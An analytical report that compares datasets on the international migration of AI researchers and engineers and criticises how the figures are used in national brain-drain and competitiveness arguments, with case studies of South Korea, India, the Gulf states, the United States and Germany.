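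The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures add up moves made at any time since graduation, some of them decades ago, rather than moves made in one year. They are close to the gaps between where researchers in the sample come from and where they work. China accounts for 57% of the sample by origin but 41% by place of work, a gap of 16 percentage points, or roughly 1,600 people in a sample of 10,000. The gap for the United States is 21 points in the other direction, or about 2,100 people.

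China can be catching up and still have a large net loss because many researchers who left years ago remain abroad, while more of the recent graduates stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, likewise describe American strength in AI as enduring and built on Chinese talent.

### AI workers in Europe

Interface switched to Revelio's data for its 2026 brief. It used a language model to sort profiles and identified about 1.6 million AI workers in 84 countries. It then compared September 2025 with April 2024. Its narrowest group, AI researchers and engineers, consists of people whose jobs involve deep learning.

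According to Science|Business' *More tech workers are now moving from the US to Europe* (2026), that group grew by 65% in Germany, to more than 17,000 people, by 87% in the Netherlands and by 117% in Italy, but shrank by 45% in France. The article describes Germany and the Netherlands as having attracted thousands of researchers and France as having lost them, but allows that some of the swings could be due to method.

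The changes in Interface's counts are too large to come mainly from migration. Interface counted each country's AI workers on two dates, not moves between countries. Germany's count grew by 65%, or about 6,700 researchers and engineers, in 17 months. LinkedIn's rate implies that migration adds only about 1% a year to Germany's AI workforce, which LinkedIn defines more broadly. The share of Germany's AI workers with a German degree also rose, from 46% to 49.8%, which would be unlikely if most of the growth had come from abroad.

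Classification errors could explain some of the remaining difference. The language model classified 80 of 100 test profiles correctly. Germany has more than 75,000 software and data workers in the group just below researchers and engineers. If the model wrongly counted 5% of them as researchers and engineers, it would add about 3,750 people, more than a fifth of the total for that higher group. Errors that stay the same from year to year affect growth rates less, but the errors may change as people change how they describe their work.

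France is a good test because BCG's tracker also appears to rely on Revelio. BCG found that France increased its share of internationally mobile AI workers in 2025. A country could attract a larger share of movers while its AI workforce shrinks, but a 45% loss would require an exodus or mass layoffs. Official French data point to a milder decline. According to Interface, France issued 7.9% fewer long-term talent visas in 2025, and 15.9% fewer to salaried workers.

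The brief also concludes that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than in the other direction. Science|Business traces this finding to a separate Revelio study, which is weak evidence about AI workers because it covered tech workers in general and found only a very small advantage for Europe.

### Whether the counts conflict

LinkedIn's rates and Zeki's net flows both cover 2025. Dividing each by the number of AI workers in its dataset puts them on a common scale. The table is based on LinkedIn's country charts and on the assumption that Zeki's unit is people per month.

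| Country | LinkedIn, net migration as a share of AI talent | Zeki, net movers in 2025 | Zeki, as a share of authors and inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | +9% | +31 | +1.0% |
| United States | about +1% | +312 | +0.1% |
| Germany | +0.9% | −29 | −0.1% |
| Singapore | +0.5% | −31 | −0.5% |
| South Korea | −0.3% | −21 | −0.4% |
| Israel | −0.5% | −23 | −0.4% |
| India | −1.3% | −203 | −0.4% |

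The LinkedIn and Zeki datasets agree on the direction of net migration for five of the seven countries, and almost agree on the size of the losses in South Korea and Israel. They disagree about Germany and Singapore, which may be attracting engineers while losing researchers. But Zeki's net losses there are only about 30 people in each country, and a few late profile updates could reverse them. Canada is a similar case, with Zeki showing a loss of 85 people and LinkedIn's country charts showing a gain close to zero.

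For the United States, the sources mostly measure different things. LinkedIn and Zeki both show more AI workers arriving than leaving in 2025. In Zeki's data, the margin has become much smaller among authors and inventors. Among AI workers generally, one of LinkedIn's two sets of rates shows the margin growing and the other shows it shrinking. BCG found that the American share of AI arrivals fell, which is consistent with these results because a country can receive a smaller share of the world's movers and still have more arrivals than departures.

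As a share of India's AI workers, LinkedIn shows a larger loss (1.3%) than Zeki (0.4%). Their original figures can't be compared directly, because LinkedIn's −1.28 is in people per 10,000 members per year and Zeki's −16.9 is in people per month. ThePrint gave the −16.9 without a unit in an article that also used LinkedIn's data, so readers could easily mistake Zeki's loss for the larger one.

BCG's data help explain why India's net loss is not larger. India is among the top three destinations for AI workers, but most of the arrivals come from the United States, the United Kingdom, the UAE and Canada, which suggests that they are mostly Indians returning home.

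The sources differ more sharply on Chinese-trained workers in the United States. Interface found that their share of the American AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between 2024 and 2025, while Carnegie Endowment found that their share of elite researchers there rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Both could be true, since Carnegie's elite researchers are conference authors, who make up a tiny part of the workforce, and the periods differ. The Chinese-trained share of the workforce can also fall without anyone leaving if other groups grow faster, and the Indian-trained share rose from 15.6% to 19.0%. Interface's interpretation that Chinese talent is increasingly going home needs evidence of actual returns.

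Agreement between these sources is stronger evidence when they don't share data. BCG and Interface's 2026 brief are not independent of LinkedIn, because both use data from Revelio, which draws on LinkedIn profiles. Zeki is partly independent, because it selects people by their published work but follows them through online career histories, which are subject to the same delays as LinkedIn profiles. Carnegie Endowment has the most independent sample, because it starts from a conference's list of authors, but that sample can't be used to confirm an annual migration rate. Visa records are entirely independent of LinkedIn, although the French ones cover far more than AI workers.

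## How the figures are used in arguments about brain drain and competitiveness

Journalists, business groups and research institutes mostly cite LinkedIn's migration rates in arguments about national policy. They tend to treat a gain in AI workers as a sign that a country's policies work, and a loss as a sign that its pay, universities or immigration rules need fixing. The rates show whether a country gained or lost AI workers but not why, so these arguments need other evidence.

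### The Gulf states

The National links the UAE's second place to the country's push into AI, including heavy investment in infrastructure, education and research. 유 credits oil-funded investment for the gains in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and mentions tax breaks as an attraction of Europe's small states. Neither article tests whether these factors caused the migration.

The Gulf attracts skilled workers of all kinds, as BCG's tracker shows, and some AI workers would have moved there even if no Gulf government had an AI policy.

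Comparing growth rates would help to separate the two explanations. Migration enlarged the UAE's AI workforce by about 9% in 2025. If it also enlarged the country's whole LinkedIn membership by 9%, the UAE was no more attractive to AI workers than to LinkedIn members in general. If the figure for all members was 3%, something drew AI workers in particular. LinkedIn has the data to calculate this, but the World Bank's public dataset on members in all fields stops at 2022.

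AI talent concentration rose by 121% in the UAE and 113% in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2025, which would not have happened if AI workers had only arrived in proportion to everyone else. But it rose almost as fast in India, which was losing AI workers. According to Lynch, people in the UAE are among the fastest in the world at learning AI engineering skills, so some of the UAE's new AI workers probably lived there already.

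Even if a country attracts AI workers in particular, private employers could be the reason. To isolate the effect of a visa, researchers would need to compare workers who qualify for it with similar workers who don't, before and after the visa was introduced. Visa records would also show how many AI workers used it.

A single country's trend can be a misleading guide to the effects of its policies. BCG attributes the worldwide slowdown in skilled migration to geopolitical uncertainty, weak hiring and tighter migration policies, notably in Canada and the UK. Yet the UK's net gain of AI workers grew in 2025 in both of LinkedIn's sets of rates. Anyone who attributes the UAE's rise to its policies would, by the same reasoning, have to attribute the UK's rise to its tighter rules.

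A net rate can also rise because fewer people leave. This may have happened in 2025, since the Center for Global Development reports that 8.5% fewer highly skilled people changed countries in the year to August.

### South Korea

South Korea's rate is close to zero, but it has prompted some of the strongest warnings. In June 2025 the Sustainable Growth Initiative (SGI), the research institute of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reported that the country had a net loss of 0.36 AI workers per 10,000 people in 2024 and ranked 35th among the 38 OECD members. The Asia Business Daily's *"The More Capable, the More They Leave"... Korea's AI Talent Outflow Worsens* reports that SGI contrasted this loss with the gains in Luxembourg, Germany and the United States, giving the same values as the 2025 AI Index.

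The AI Index data cannot give an exact rank among all 38 OECD members because it had no 2024 rate for Slovakia. It is safer to say "fourth from the bottom", above Israel, Hungary and Turkey.

Korean sources also misstate the rate as a share of all people instead of LinkedIn members. SGI wrote "people", and in July 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported the figure as an OECD "AI Talent Mobility Index" per 10,000 people. The following February, the newspaper reported it as a loss per 100,000 people. In a country of 51 million, the first version would mean a net loss of about 1,800 AI workers a year and the second about 180. Going by LinkedIn's data, South Korea loses roughly 0.3% of its AI workers a year. Applied to the Bank of Korea's estimate of 57,000 AI workers, that is about 190 people, so the second version happens to be more realistic. The February article also says that the loss widened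 from 0.30 in 2023, but LinkedIn changed its definition of AI talent between the two editions being compared.

SGI blamed short-term performance targets, seniority-based pay, weak research infrastructure and too few chances to work with foreign researchers. It also argued that the best performers are the most likely to leave. LinkedIn's rate can't support either claim, because it counts every AI worker equally and doesn't record why anyone moved. SGI also had broader data showing that the number of professionals leaving the country rose from 125,000 to 129,000 between 2019 and 2021, while the number of foreign professionals arriving fell from 47,000 to 45,000. These figures show a much larger imbalance than the AI rate does, but they cover all professions, and the pandemic disrupted travel for much of the period.

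The Bank of Korea has better evidence on pay. The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025) reports that the central bank found a net outflow of AI workers in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, and that about 11,000 Korean AI workers were abroad by 2024. These findings don't independently confirm LinkedIn's rate, because the bank used LinkedIn profiles compiled by Revelio, as Seo explains in *Low pay for AI talent is driving skilled workers overseas, BOK warns*. In the same data, the number of AI workers in South Korea more than doubled over those years despite the outflow, from 27,000 to 57,000, though some of that growth may reflect more Koreans joining LinkedIn.

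*한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권보경, 2026), a report from the steelmaker POSCO's research institute, gives more of the bank's findings. AI workers in South Korea earn a premium of 6%, compared with 25% in the United States, 18% in Canada and 15% in Britain and France. Within South Korea, the AI specialisms with higher premiums tend to lose fewer people. That pattern is much better evidence than the national migration rate that pay affects whether people leave, though specialisms also differ in other ways, such as how easily their skills transfer abroad.

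Emigrants may care more about the difference in salaries between countries than about the premium. The outflow continued while the premium rose from 1.3% in 2010 to 6% in 2024. 권보경 puts starting pay for a new AI PhD at about $30,000 in South Korea and $114,000 in the United States.

The South Korean government has responded to concerns about losing talent, though there is no evidence that LinkedIn's rate prompted the response. It planned to name 20 "national scientists" a year from the second half of 2026, each with 100 million won (about $72,000) in annual research funding. In May 2026 the science ministry chose seven universities to specialise in AI, each to receive 24 billion won over eight years. 권보경 objects that the plans to bring people back fund research but do little about the pay gap. Koreans in Silicon Valley reportedly say that to return they would also need powerful computers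 and large projects.

In *주요국 AI 인재 양성 및 유치 정책*, a policy comparison from South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, 윤보성 and 진회승 trace efforts to train and attract AI workers to a 2019 national AI strategy, which predates the recent warnings, and list the net outflow among the remaining problems. Others have used the rate to argue for different remedies. Financial News (2025) cited SGI's figure in a commentary urging the government to attract more foreign specialists, while 유 wrote in November 2026 that the latest rate, −0.35, proved that pay and a rigid research culture were driving developers out. The rate had barely changed in a year, and it does not support one remedy over the other.

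Stanford FSI's *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future* reports that 56 professors at Seoul National University moved abroad over four years, a detail that LinkedIn's rate cannot show. The average is only 14 a year, but losing a professor also affects students and research groups.

### India

ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) contrasts LinkedIn's measure of India's AI skills with the net loss of 16.9 in Zeki's data, but does not name Zeki as the source.

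ThePrint also misreads India's score of 3.0 on relative AI skill penetration, which compares how common AI skills are in similar occupations across countries. The article concludes that India has more workers with AI skills on their profiles than any other country, but the score doesn't measure how many workers have those skills.

The comparison with Germany holds up better because the two countries had similar numbers of authors and inventors, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. India's net loss of 16.9 was about seven times Germany's 2.4, and size alone does not explain that gap.

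ThePrint also infers that Indian AI workers are starting to stay home because the United States has become less accessible. It bases this on the sharp fall in the number of AI researchers moving to the United States. But that figure covers people from every country, and Indians who no longer move to the United States may go to Dubai or Berlin instead. In Interface's data, the Indian-trained share of the American AI workforce rose in 2025, which is also evidence against ThePrint's inference.

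유 uses LinkedIn data for both growth and loss, which avoids mixing datasets, and calls it a paradox that India has the second-fastest growth in AI talent concentration and the third-highest rate of loss. The two findings are largely compatible, since the growth was about seven times the loss to migration. The article also says that India is handing its talent to large technology companies and the Middle East, but a net migration rate doesn't show where people went.

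### The United States and Germany

Analysts using different measures have reached opposite conclusions about the United States. Lynch reports the fall in arrivals shown in Zeki's data under the heading "America's Draw Fades". Five months later, the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent. 유 uses LinkedIn's rate to argue that the United States, in 11th place, did badly for a country that invests so much. But the rate doesn't include investment, and small countries can top the ranking with far fewer arrivals than the United States.

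A September 2026 LinkedIn press release called Germany a "hidden champion" because AI workers made up a larger share of members there than in the other markets it studied, including the United States, India, Britain and France. That ranking depends on which countries are compared, since Israel, Singapore and Luxembourg all have higher concentrations in the AI Index. LinkedIn also chose the more flattering measure by focusing on concentration, as Germany's net gain from migration had fallen by about half or more in 2025. BCG found a similar weakening among skilled workers in general, with 9% fewer arriving and 3% more leaving.

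### The World Bank's study of digital workers

Liu and Khurana, in *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI*, describe a World Bank study that used LinkedIn data to examine highly skilled digital workers, a much broader group than AI talent. It covers several countries, such as Pakistan, that have no rate in the AI Index. The study divides the number of people leaving by the number arriving:

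| People leaving for each person who arrived, 2022 | Countries |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | Bangladesh, Lebanon, Nigeria, Ukraine |
| 2 to 3 | Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, India, Morocco, Pakistan, South Africa |
| 0.5 or fewer | Australia, Canada, Cyprus |

The ratio of departures to arrivals shows how lopsided migration is but not how many people move. If 400 people leave a country and 100 arrive, the ratio is 4 and the net loss is 300. If 40,000 leave and 20,000 arrive, the ratio is 2 but the net loss is 20,000. In Brazil, more than twice as many digital workers left as arrived in 2022, yet the net loss of AI workers in 2025 was only about 0.2% of the total. The years and groups differ, but both results can be true if few people move in either direction.

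The ratios for Russia and Lebanon probably reflect the crises of 2022 more than the market for digital skills. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, and Lebanon was in the middle of a financial collapse. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* describes the ratios for all four of the worst-affected countries in the present tense, as a continuing obstacle to AI development.

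Liu and Khurana are more careful, calling the LinkedIn data a partial view and recommending that it be combined with other sources, preferably administrative records and representative surveys. They still draw broad policy advice from it, including digital skills in schools, subsidised training and simpler visas. Most of that advice would be sensible whatever the true ratios were.

### Competitiveness rankings

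Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an online ranking of countries by their AI activity, includes net AI talent migration in its score. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) explains that four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed a set of weights, and the tool uses the median. Migration has 9.52% of the weight within the economy category, which has 22.86% of the total, so migration has about 2.2% of the weight in a country's overall score.

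The tool converts each indicator to a scale on which the lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

With LinkedIn's 2024 rates, Israel would score 0 for migration, South Korea 16, the United States 29 and Luxembourg 100. The 13-point gap between South Korea and the United States would change the overall score by only about 0.3 points, and the full gap between Israel and Luxembourg would change it by 2.2. In the 2023 ranking, the United States led China by about 30 points, while only about 9 points separated third place from tenth. Migration could therefore move a mid-ranked country by a place or two, but it has almost no effect at the top of the ranking.

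Fattorini and colleagues reduced the weight of LinkedIn's migration rates because the rates cover only 69% of the tool's 36 countries. The other countries receive the median value. China is presumably one of them, so its score includes a middling migration rate that isn't based on Chinese data.

LinkedIn's data as a whole affect the overall score more than the migration rate alone does. Its measures of migration, AI hiring, AI skill penetration and AI talent concentration together make up a third of the economy category. The diversity category, worth 2.86% of the total, consists entirely of a gender measure based on LinkedIn data. LinkedIn data therefore account for about a tenth of the overall score, and anything that distorts LinkedIn's membership in a country affects several indicators at once.

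These weights describe the 2024 version. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) announced a streamlined set of indicators in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, which may have changed the weights. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports that India is behind only the United States and China in the new ranking. India also had one of the world's highest rates of AI talent loss in the same year, 2024. If the migration rate still has a weight of around 2%, a country can rank this high despite losing talent at such a rate.

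### Whether emigration is a loss

SGI estimates that South Korea spends about 215 million won of public money on educating each graduate and loses another 341 million won in tax when that person emigrates, a total of some 556 million won. This is the classic argument about brain drain, that one country pays for an education and another gets the benefit.

The calculation assumes that emigrants never come back. If the tax estimate covers a 40-year career and earnings are steady, an engineer who spends five years abroad costs the state about 43 million won in lost tax, and the education isn't wasted. The engineer may also return with skills that were hard to acquire at home. SGI recognised this and recommended encouraging movement in both directions rather than trying to stop people from leaving.

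LinkedIn's rate can capture return migration. An AI worker who leaves India in 2020 and comes back in 2025 counts as a loss in the first year and a gain in the second. But LinkedIn ignores nationality, so the rate doesn't separate returning Indians from foreigners moving to India. It also counts someone who comes back to run a laboratory the same as someone who comes back after failing to find work.

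The migration rate doesn't count the ways emigrants benefit their home country from abroad. They send money to their families, which can pay for school fees or a new business. They also invest at home, hire former colleagues and pass on what they have learned. If an Indian engineer in California opens an office in Bengaluru and hires 50 local programmers, India's migration rate doesn't change. Liu and Khurana recommend that governments draw on the skills and knowledge of digital workers abroad.

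The chance to emigrate can also encourage people to study. *Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries* (Beine, Docquier and Rapoport, 2008) compared 127 countries and found that better prospects of skilled emigration led more people to get an education. Countries with few educated workers and low emigration rates tended to have a net gain in educated workers, but more countries had a net loss. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI workers, a small and unusually mobile group.

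A net migration rate can make a gain in AI workers look like a loss. Suppose 100 more people in a country train in machine learning because they hope to get a job abroad, and 40 of them leave. The country has 60 more AI workers than it would have had otherwise, but LinkedIn records 40 departures.
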